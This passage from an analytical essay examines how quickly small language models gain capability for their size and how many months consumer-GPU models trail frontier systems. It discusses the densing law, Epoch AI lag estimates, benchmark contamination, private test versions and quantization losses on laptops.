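| Xiao and colleagues, first version, slope 0.0073 | 3.1 months | 14 times |
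| Xiao and colleagues, first version, headline figure | 3.3 months | 12 times |
| Tsinghua University, journal version | 3.5 months | 11 times |
| Puri, mean score of 0.35 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The two methods have little in common. Puri looked at the lower quartile of sizes instead of the record holder, and used no reference models, loss or fitted exchange rate. The agreement is good evidence that the three-month figure is not just a product of Xiao and colleagues' formulas.

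The data are less independent. BBH and MATH are in both sets of benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro is based on MMLU. The periods also overlap. Puri's preprint dates from January 2026, but the leaderboard closed on March 13, 2025 (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*), so both estimates describe the period up to spring 2025. Both would be too high if developers were tuning their models for these popular tests, and Puri acknowledges that many people suspect they were.

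Puri's method also has a weakness, because anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard and many entries were variants of a few popular base models. If hobbyists uploaded hundreds of variants of one good 7B model, the lower quartile would fall even though nobody had made a better small model.

### Extrapolating to December 2026

If density kept doubling every 3.5 months from February 2023 to December 2026, it would have doubled 13.1 times in those 46 months, growing by a factor of about 9,000. A model with about 7 million parameters should then match the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. Its weights would take up about 14 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

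This is almost certainly false. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series has 0.8 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and scored only 9 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 32 for the 9B model. Most of Xiao and colleagues' reference models, which included one with 5 million parameters and one with 31 million, scored at chance. Those results are not decisive, since the 5-million-parameter model was trained on at most about 315 million tokens of text, and a modern developer would use far more.

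More text might not be enough, though. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes experiments in which researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and modular addition, into ordinary text. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them reliably. The small ones learned a little from each example, but further training on common text overwrote it. Exams such as MMLU test many things that are rare in ordinary text.

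Parameter counts become ambiguous for models as small as 7 million parameters. The sizes that Xiao and colleagues list for their reference models exactly match the parameters in the layers, leaving out the tables that translate between tokens and numbers. These tables are a small part of a 27B model. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the smallest reference model's width of 256 numbers per token, a single table would need 25.6 million parameters. A much smaller vocabulary would shrink the table, but text would then be split into more tokens.

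The law can fail at 7 million parameters and still describe the models it was fitted to. If the density below 0.1 applies to the 65B version of Llama 1, that model had fewer than 6.5 billion effective parameters. MiniCPM-3-4B, with a density of about 3, had roughly 12 billion. By this measure, a 4B model had overtaken a 65B one by 2024. A 7-million-parameter model would need a density of about 900 to do the same.

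The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the doubling time. At 3.3 months, 4 million parameters should be enough to match the 65B model. At 5 months the figure is about 110 million, and at 8 months about 1.2 billion. The benchmark scores reported earlier allow a rough check on which rate is nearest the truth, using pairs of models that have similar scores but very different sizes:

| Test and score | Older, larger model | Newer, smaller model | Size ratio | Months apart | Implied doubling time |
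|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 42–44% | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-2B, reasoning off | 13.5 | 12 | 3.2 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 54–57% | Phi-3 Medium (14B) | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 8.2 | 12 | 3.9 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 54–55% | Phi-3 Medium (14B) | Qwen3.5-2B, reasoning off | 7 | 23 | 8.2 months |

Each row compares only one pair of models, and another small model may have reached the same score sooner. The first row probably overstates the pace, because Gemma 3 27B was a weak starting point on GPQA Diamond, where the smaller Phi-4 had already scored higher. Even so, the law's rate is near the fast end of this range. On MMLU-Pro, growth stays close to that rate only with reasoning mode, which the law was not meant to include.

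### Why density might grow more slowly in tiny models

Extending the trend down to 7 million parameters requires assuming that progress multiplies density by the same factor at every model size. This is close to what Tsinghua University researchers describe as the core hypothesis behind the measure, which is that models of different sizes should have the same density if they are fully trained with the same process.

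The formula for the loss shows what that requires. With plenty of training text, only the term aN^−α matters. A better training method that lowers a multiplies density equally at all sizes. But Xiao and colleagues suggest that better data, algorithms and architecture raise the exponent α. If it rises to α′, density becomes proportional to

$$N^{\alpha'/\alpha-1}$$

which is greater for larger models. Tiny models would then gain the least, and a trend measured on models with billions of parameters would overstate what a model with a few million can do.

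The evidence favors unequal gains across model sizes. Between Qwen generations, the Artificial Analysis score nearly doubled at about 9 billion parameters but rose much less at 0.8 billion, although the test may be too hard to register progress in such weak models. Research on training compute also supports this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 from changes that would help a model of any size.

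### Objections to the measured rate

The curve follows only the record holders, so it is a poor guide to a typical model. Records also tend to rise when more developers release models, even if the average doesn't change, and the models most heavily tuned for the tests are the most likely to set them. The record is still reasonable for a household user to track, since anyone can download the best model of a given size. Puri's estimate did not depend on any single record holder and came out almost the same.

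The choice of reference family is a bigger problem. In the formula for effective parameters, the exponent is −1/α, so the measured growth rate is inversely proportional to the reference family's α. If the team had estimated α 20% lower, the same scores would have given a doubling time of 2.8 months instead of 3.5. The team estimated α from models with fewer than a billion parameters, then applied it to models hundreds of times larger. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) briefly cite the reliance on tiny in-house reference models as one of their reasons for distrusting the law.

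Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty with training compute. They used three generations of Llama as reference models to convert capability gains into compute savings. For the models with the most efficient training methods, the estimated saving was 8-fold a year with Llama 1 as the reference, 4-fold with Llama 2 and 30-fold with Llama 3.1. Puri's method avoids this difficulty by comparing model sizes directly at a fixed score, so its agreement with the densing law is stronger evidence than another fit with reference models would be.

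Near a benchmark's ceiling, a given gain in score also produces a larger gain in effective parameters. On a test where scores run from 0 to 100%, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as large a fall in estimated loss as going from 50% to 60%, and the formula then magnifies the difference. If the estimated loss is below what a reference model of any size could reach with a trillion tokens, the model has no effective size at all. This could easily happen, because many current models have trained on far more than a trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing benchmarks as models master them. Puri's threshold of 0.35 was well below the leaderboard's highest score of 0.52, so a ceiling can't explain that estimate.

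### Smaller models with more training

Sturgeon and Chan also ask why the law counts parameters instead of compute. Developers may simply have been using more compute to train small models. By the formula given earlier, training the 65B Llama 1 took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Training the 8B version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens took more, about 7.2 × 10²³, although the smaller model needs less compute to run.

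Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point, because they used the same leaderboard and six benchmarks as Puri but held training compute fixed instead of size. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, in four periods up to March 2025. On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, the old curve still fit newer models, with the share below it staying within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept exceeding the curve, and on IFEval they did so somewhat at first.

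Small models were thus getting much better for their size while, on four of the six tests, models in general were getting little better for their training compute. Much of the growth in density must have come from training small models for longer. But Zhang and colleagues' check would miss slow progress. The later periods lasted only three months each, and a drop from 98% to 96% would mean that twice as many models as intended had beaten the curve.

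Longer-run data do show gains in training efficiency, but at a slower rate than the densing law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an estimate, based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, that the training compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). The two rates are compatible if developers keep adding training text. Halving every 3.5 months reduces model size 10.8-fold in a year, while halving every 8.4 months reduces compute 2.7-fold. Because compute is proportional to size times tokens, training text would have to grow about fourfold a year to make up the difference. This is only an illustration, since the two estimates cover mostly different years, but Meta's increase from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens in 14 months was even faster.

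This matters for forecasts, though not to someone running a model at home, who doesn't pay for the training. More text reduces only the second term of the loss formula, so once that term is small, further growth in density has to come from better methods or better data.

### One law or several

Other doubling times for small models measure different things. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best Artificial Analysis score available on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, a doubling every 10.7 months. That figure does not contradict the densing law, which describes how quickly the number of parameters needed to reach a given score halves.

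Differences between skills are harder to reconcile with a single growth rate. In June 2026 the Chinese company Sina released VibeThinker-3B, which performed about as well in mathematics and coding as models with 200 to 333 times as many parameters, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. It did much worse than those models on GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge. Its capability density would therefore be much higher if measured by mathematics and coding tests than by GPQA Diamond. Sina got these results by further training an existing Alibaba model to reason step by step, which means that much of the gain is outside what the densing law measures.

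Tests of factual recall give the lowest growth rate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no improvement over time among models of a given size, and presents this as a falsification of the densing law. Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis under several sets of assumptions and got the same flat trend, but they point out that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover memory for obscure facts. The law is also based on five benchmarks that don't require a model to carry out a long task with tools, so its doubling time may not apply to agents.

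## How many months single-GPU models trail the frontier

Another measure of small models' progress is the frontier lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a given score and a small model first reaching it. Calculating it requires only scores and release dates, not a reference family or a conversion of scores into parameters. The drawback is that the lag shrinks both when small models improve faster and when progress at the frontier slows.

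### A worked example

OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI's compilation (the source of many scores above) dates to December 5, 2024, scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. The first model small enough for a consumer GPU to reach that score was Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 on July 29, 2025, 236 days (nearly eight months) after o1. Two weeks earlier, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B had fallen one point short.

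The lag is only six months when measured from the score of Qwen's small model. The first frontier model to score at least 53 was o3-mini at its high setting, with 55 on January 30, 2025. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a difference of one point on the index can change the lag by almost two months.

### Epoch AI's study of consumer cards

An August 2025 study by Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by fitting one straight line to the record scores of frontier models over time and another to the records of models that fit on a single consumer GPU. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

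| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena rating | 12.4 months |

The first three results overlap, because the index included both of the exams listed below it at the time. LMArena, the only measure that uses users' votes instead of fixed questions, shows by far the longest lag. That fits Epoch AI's warning that tuning for benchmarks may make the real-world lag somewhat longer than the lag in benchmark scores.

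Small models were also catching up on LMArena. Their best rating rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier. Small models therefore gained 80 points in about 7.7 months, while the frontier took 12, so their lag shrank by 4.3 months for every 80 points they gained.

To decide which models counted, Epoch AI calculated the largest model that each generation of NVIDIA's top gaming card could hold at about four bits per parameter:

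$$\text{largest model}=\frac{\text{card memory}-\text{context}-\text{overhead}}{0.54\ \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for a context of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software needs (a GiB is 7% more than a GB). That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090, and Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion. It set the limit for the 32 GB RTX 5090 at 40 billion.

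These limits depend heavily on the memory allowance for context. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the allowance to 15 GiB. By the same formula, the limits would fall to about 11 and 25 billion parameters. But newer designs need far less memory for context. Muse Glimmer's full context takes about 1.8 GB, and with that allowance the older 24 GB card could hold a model of about 37 billion parameters.

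The lags are surprisingly short given the densing law. GPT-4 is the only closed model for which the compilation gives a size, 1.8 trillion parameters. Gemma 2 27B, which is about 67 times smaller, overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LMArena after 12 months. If the required size halves every 3.5 months, a 67-fold reduction should take 21 months. One likely reason for the gap is that the law tracks the best models for their size. GPT-4 was probably not one of them, which would have made it easier for a small model to catch.

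### Bigger cards or better models

Part of the catch-up came from the move to a larger card, which Epoch AI lists as a cause along with distillation and the growth of open models. The table uses Epoch's data to estimate how large that part was, comparing the best model under each size limit as of August 5, 2025. The last column shows how much more recent the matching frontier model is when the limit rises from 28 to 40 billion parameters.

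| Measure | Best up to 28B | Best up to 40B | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | gpt-oss-20B, 49 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 53 | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 68.9% | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-14B, 77% | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% | 1.4 |
| LMArena rating | Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 1,382 | 1.4 |

The difference on GPQA Diamond is zero because frontier scores rose in jumps, and o1 was the first model to pass both scores. On the other measures, the larger card shortened the lag by a month or two.

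Better models raised the top score much more than the higher size limit did. In December 2024 the best model under the old limit, Phi-4, scored 28 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best under the new limit of 40 billion parameters, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 32. Eight months later the best model under the new limit scored 53. Of the 25 points gained, 4 therefore came from the higher limit and 21 from better models. The split is the same whichever change is counted first.

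Even those four points may be due more to how Epoch AI calculated the limit than to the card. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 exceeds the old limit by only a few billion parameters, and a 24 GB card can hold it if the context uses less memory than Epoch AI assumed.

### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI has not updated this study. *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject through October 2026, has no later estimate for consumer GPUs. Newer scores still allow rough calculations.

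The first set uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's data published in May 2026 include several small models, and the table matches each with the first frontier model to reach about the same level.

| Small model | Released | Index | Frontier model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Jun 2024 | 122.5 | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 15 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 131.1 | o1-preview (Sep 2024) | 6 months |
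| Magistral Small | Jun 2025 | 133.2 | o1-preview (Sep 2024) | 9 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Feb 2026 | 144.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 11 months |

The last row is for the version that Alibaba hosts as Qwen 3.5 Flash. These lags are upper limits, because another small model may have reached the same level sooner. They are also imprecise, because the scores have wide margins of error (usually 90% intervals or similar). The Qwen model's interval runs from 141 to 151, which could place it anywhere from o1's level to slightly above GPT-5's. The two exams from the 2025 study give some support to the 11-month estimate. On both, Qwen's own figures for the model are within a point of those that Epoch AI lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are 84% on GPQA Diamond and 86% on MMLU-Pro.

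The lag is shorter on the Artificial Analysis index for the same period. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting with a score of 42, and Gemma 4 31B matched it at the low setting with 39. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, so Qwen3.5 27B was between six and eight months behind and Gemma 4 31B was nearly eight. But this comparison understates how far both models trail the frontier, because GPT-5 also has a high setting, and some other frontier model may have reached 42 before GPT-5 did.

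Two figures from late summer 2026 seem to conflict. Mozilla published a report on open models on September 15, with data up to September 1. It put the best open model that runs on one GPU at 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points below the leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. But two weeks before Mozilla's cutoff, Willison had reported a score of 52 for Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a consumer card.

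The 12-point difference most likely arose because Mozilla's chart left out the new Qwen model. With it, the gap to the leader would have been about 11 points. The choice of GPU doesn't explain the difference. The article doesn't say which card Mozilla meant, but its example of a single-GPU model, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, needs at least 180 GB on a B300, a data-center card. A memory limit that high should raise the best score. A change of scale is also an unlikely explanation, since Mozilla used version 4.1.1 of the index and Artificial Analysis had introduced version 4.1 in June.

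That score also allows a rough estimate in months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched the large open model GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its level on the index. Qwen3.8 27B scored one point less than GLM-5.2. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, so the small model was about five and a half months behind, or slightly more if an earlier closed model had already scored 52. The estimate combines two snapshots of an index that changes often, and it covers only one model at the most favorable time.

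By December, single-GPU models compared less favorably with the frontier. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates capability across its tests on a fixed basis so that models from different years can be compared. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese-language news summary. In Artificial Analysis' December 5 list, *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*, the best models with 4 to 40 billion parameters had 300 points. They were Qwen4-35B-A3B, released the day before, and Inkling 2 Mini.

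Neither source gives the date when a closed model first reached 300 points, so the 68-point gap can't be converted exactly into months. The lag must be more than three months, because Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached at least 337 points 93 days before December 3.

Small models appear to have made little progress on this index since August. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* from November 20, the three-month-old Qwen3.8 27B had 303 points, slightly more than the newest models had in December. But it is too early to call this a slowdown. The firm revises its scores, and Nanbeige4.3-33B fell from 306 to 299 between the two lists under the same name. Qwen4-35B-A3B also has a clear lead over Qwen3.8 27B on version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

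### Open models that need a server

The much shorter lags reported in the news usually describe open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that the best of these models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The method is more lenient than a direct comparison of scores. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag rose to six months.

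The language-model engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks the same gap on the Progress Index. For each major open model, Raschka looks for the first closed model with at least the same score and counts the days between the two releases. HeadTopics reports that most of the lags are between two and six months:

| Open model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
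| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

A model's lag behind the frontier is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but a month later it was still the best open model and the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between releases. The lags calculated above for small models are measured only at release, so they understate the average lag over time.

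Other estimates vary with the choice of test. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a lag of almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months for recent models. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Epoch AI also notes that closed labs don't always release their strongest models, and the lag behind those is longer.

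None of these figures applies to a home computer, because the leading open models need servers. Tom's Hardware reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 TB. The weights alone would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090 cards. Mozilla's report lists a configuration with at least 64 accelerators, and the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 data-center chips. Mozilla describes such a model as open but says most people who have a copy can't run it.

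The Capabilities Index gives a rough estimate of how much the restriction to one GPU adds to the lag behind closed models. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out on February 25, 2026, it was level with a closed model from 11 months earlier. Kimi K2.5, a large open model released a month before, scored 148.2, which closed models first passed with GPT-5 in August 2025. By the same strict rule, Kimi was 6.6 months behind on February 25, so the restriction added about four and a half months.

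### When home computers might reach today's frontier

Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that the most advanced capabilities were reaching consumer hardware in under a year. GPT-5 came out that month, so if the trend held, a model for one consumer card should have matched it by August 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting by April 2026, and Qwen3.8 27B came close to the much newer GPT-5.4 in August. The outcome is less certain on the Capabilities Index, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was still five points short of GPT-5 in February.

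If the lag stays at 6 to 12 months, a model that runs on one consumer GPU will match Claude Fable 5.2 between about June and December 2027. This assumes that developers keep publishing the weights of their best small models and that frontier progress neither speeds up nor slows down relative to progress in small models.

The Progress Index suggests the later end of that range. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has about 254 points and the best small models of December have 300, a gain of about 5.7 points a month. At that rate, small models would need 12 months to gain the missing 68 points. The estimate is probably optimistic, because Gemma was not the strongest small model of its time. Starting from a stronger model would make the gain over the same eight months smaller and push the date into 2028. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but nearly all of the gain came before September.

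Both dates are for a desktop PC with an expensive graphics card or a laptop with a comparable amount of memory. Many laptops have room only for a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best guide to models of that size is K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, which scored 263 points in November and 256 in December. It thus caught up with Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times its size, within eight months. If the machines with less memory stay up to eight months behind those with more, they would reach the level of Claude Fable 5.2 by about the middle or end of 2028.

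## Whether the scores hold on unseen tests and on household hardware

Benchmark scores may not carry over to new questions or to ordinary machines, but any forecast of when home computers will match today's frontier models relies on their doing so. Developers can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, and they usually measure it on servers, at 8 or 16 bits per parameter and with plenty of time for each answer.

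### Training towards the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen by accident, because people copy public benchmark questions into web pages, forum posts and datasets, and developers collect training text from the internet. A model trained many times on the same question may answer it correctly without being able to solve a similar problem.

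Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can easily raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building many practice environments that closely mimic its tasks. This is milder than training on the test questions but harder to detect, because the model never sees the questions and a search for copies finds nothing. The model does learn a real skill, though perhaps one that is little use outside that type of task. A developer who releases whichever of several versions of a model does best on the benchmark also inflates its score a little.

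The clearest experiment on contamination is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). It compared models' scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that had been public since 2021, with their scores on about 1,200 new problems called GSM1k. Researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write the new problems without help from language models, and matched the two sets in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that humans could solve. A model that has learned to solve such problems should score about the same on both.

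Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. Frontier models' scores barely dropped. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that some had partly memorized it, but this probability accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops. All the models could still solve some of the new problems.

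Drops of that size are small next to the gains since 2023. On MMLU-Pro, the best score at 7–9B rose by 57.5 points between Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B. If the newer score were 13 points too high and the older one accurate, the gain would still be 44.5 points, or 77% of the published figure. This estimate is rough because the 13-point figure comes from a different test and from models that predate reasoning mode. Developers have since made practice on automatically graded tasks a much larger part of training, so the inflation could be greater now.

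Some of the reported gains also come from developers' own tests. According to Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen reported a rise from 49.3 to 79.0 between its last two 27B models on QwenSWEBench, a coding test that nobody outside the company can reproduce. The newer model also improved in independent testing, scoring 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August against 38 for its predecessor. That result rules out careless measurement by Qwen but not training towards the tests, because most of those in the index were still public.

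### Public and private tests

The lags mentioned earlier, 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, are estimates based on nine public and eight private tests. The estimates combine about 110 lags, each measured at one score threshold on one test.

Open models are thus about four months further behind when developers can't see the questions. Training towards public tests is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Open models trail most in reasoning, and all the benchmarks in that category are private, so the kind of task may matter too. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up badly. Closed labs may also have had an advantage on some of the private tests, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the eight.

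These lags are for open models of any size. If the lag for small models grows by the same amount on private tests, the earlier estimate of 6 to 12 months for a single consumer GPU becomes roughly 10 to 16 months.

### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis has been moving its index towards questions that developers can't see. Held-out material rose from about 20% of version 4.1 to 40% of version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in September, saying it wanted to prevent "gaming". Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on October 27, is the first in which private datasets make up the majority. Tests with private questions or answers carry about 60% of the weight in its score.

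Small models did far worse on the new version. The August figures below are for version 4.1.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 63. The version 5 figures come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late October.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model at the time | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest reasoning setting | 52 | 20 |
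| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 35 | 10 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | – | 20 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | – | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer (30B) | – | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | – | 2 |

Qwen3.8 27B went from 83% of the leader's score in August to 34% by late October. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November, did no better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM's score of 11 was the highest for an open model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters.

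The new tests may simply be harder. The blogger datamager argues that scores on the index routinely fall for this reason, and notes that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later even though the best models had clearly improved. After adjusting for the difficulty of each test, datamager found that the gap between open and closed models was narrower in August 2026 than at any time since early 2023. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own choice of benchmarks, also found that open models were catching up about twice as fast in each new era of AI development as in the one before.

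Neither result settles the matter, because adjusting for difficulty doesn't remove the effect of training towards the tests, and both analyses came out before the index moved to mostly private data. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

A rough calculation shows how much of Qwen's fall greater difficulty could explain. If a test becomes harder for every model alike, the S-shaped curve described earlier predicts that the log-odds of each model's score, ln(p/(1 − p)), will fall by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can serve as a yardstick. On version 4.2 it scored 4 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't have exceeded the August maximum of 63, so on the August version Astra would have scored about 67 at most. On version 5 it scored 57:

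$$\ln\frac{0.67}{0.33}-\ln\frac{0.57}{0.43}\approx 0.43$$

The same shift would have taken Qwen3.8 27B from 52 to 41, but it scored 20. By this estimate, about 11 of the 32 points that Qwen lost are due to harder tests, and the other 21 are due to something that affected Qwen more than Astra. The estimate is crude, because points on versions 4.1.1 and 4.2 are not quite equivalent and an average of nine tests doesn't follow a single curve.

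The 21 points are an upper limit on the effect of training towards the old tests, because version 5 also measures different skills. About 60% of its weight is on tasks that require tools. In AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%, an agent has up to 500 turns to produce documents from the files of a simulated business project. Another 15% depends on recalling facts and admitting ignorance, which small models were already weak at. Even the order of the closed models changed, with Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 but 7 points behind it on version 5.

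There is also little sign that Qwen3.8 27B was trained towards the old tests more than large open models were. In August it was a point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in October it was three points behind that model's mid-August version. It still scored slightly higher than MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters according to Willison (2026), and K2 Horizon, which has 375 billion. Its ability for its size therefore holds up against other open models, but much less well against closed frontier models.

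Version 5 scores are not yet enough to measure how fast small models have improved on hidden questions, because most older small models don't have one. When Raschka (2026) collected the scores on November 2, only 15 of the 87 open models in the collection that had a page on the Artificial Analysis site had a version 5 score. Among the models with scores, quiz results were a poor guide to performance on version 5. Muse Glimmer was within six points of Qwen3.8 27B on GPQA Diamond but scored less than a third as high on version 5.

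### What compression costs

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few permitted values, usually stored in about 4 bits on a household machine. The rounding errors change the model's probabilities for the next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two candidates are close, the compressed model may produce a different one from the original.

The loss at 8 bits is small. NVIDIA's 8-bit score for Qwen3.6-27B on GPQA Diamond was less than two points below Qwen's own figure, a difference that chance alone could produce. PrismML reported a larger loss for its 1.125-bit version of the same model, whose tool-use score fell from about 80 to 66, raising the failure rate from about 20% to 34%. If these scores were the chances of getting a single step right, the original would complete five steps in a row 33% of the time and the compressed version 13%.

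Tool use may suffer more because one wrong character in a file name makes a command fail, whereas a model that makes a mistake in the middle of a calculation can correct it before giving an answer. PrismML's figures cover one model and one unusually severe method of compression, so they don't show whether the same pattern holds at 4 bits.

Models quantized to 4 bits are known to lose accuracy on long texts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five quantization methods on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 8-bit versions lost 0.8% of their accuracy on average. The 4-bit versions lost considerably more, especially on tasks with long inputs, where the worst drop was 59%. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English.

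The results varied so much that the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of the loss. On one task, a 4-bit method that barely affected Qwen2.5 72B reduced Llama 3.1 70B's performance by 32%. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may tolerate compression better or worse. Loss on long inputs is still a concern for an agent on a home computer, because its transcript soon grows long. Benchmarks with short questions, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, would not show most of this loss.

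### Tests on laptops

In late 2026 the blogger Lasn tested three 4-bit Gemma 4 models on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory, writing down the right answers before running the models. The smallest, E4B, took all 138 checks. The two larger ones took only 87, because other programs had used up too much of the laptop's memory by the time Lasn reached the rest. These are the results on the 87 checks that all three completed:

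| Model | File size | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.6 GB | 80 | 82 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.2 GB | 84 | 81 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 14.6 GB | 84 | 80 |

All three models handled simple tool use well, each making at most one mistake in 14 questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether to call one of three functions and with what arguments. The 12B model's only error was to put the wrong owner in a request for a software project, even though the question named the right one.

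E4B did less well on more demanding tasks. With reasoning off, it passed 5 of 8 checks on database queries, 2 of 6 on text-matching patterns and 3 of 6 on acting as an agent over several steps. With reasoning on, it passed 8, 3 and 5 of these, and its total across all 138 checks rose from 107 to 121.

Reasoning, however, made all three models worse at programming. The 26B model wrote ten working JavaScript functions out of ten in 51 seconds with reasoning off, but five in 14 minutes with it on. This conflicts with the benchmark results, perhaps partly because the settings differed. Lasn always had the models choose the most likely token and gave them a context of 32,768 tokens. Artificial Analysis normally adds some randomness for reasoning models and lets them write as much as their developers allow.

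The sample is too small to rank the three models. A score of 84 out of 87 is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90% to 99%, and a score of 80 with a rate of 84% to 96%. The real uncertainty is greater because 40 of the 87 checks come from ten sentences. The test measures how 4-bit models perform on a laptop, but Lasn had no full-precision versions to compare, so it can't measure how much performance they lost through compression.

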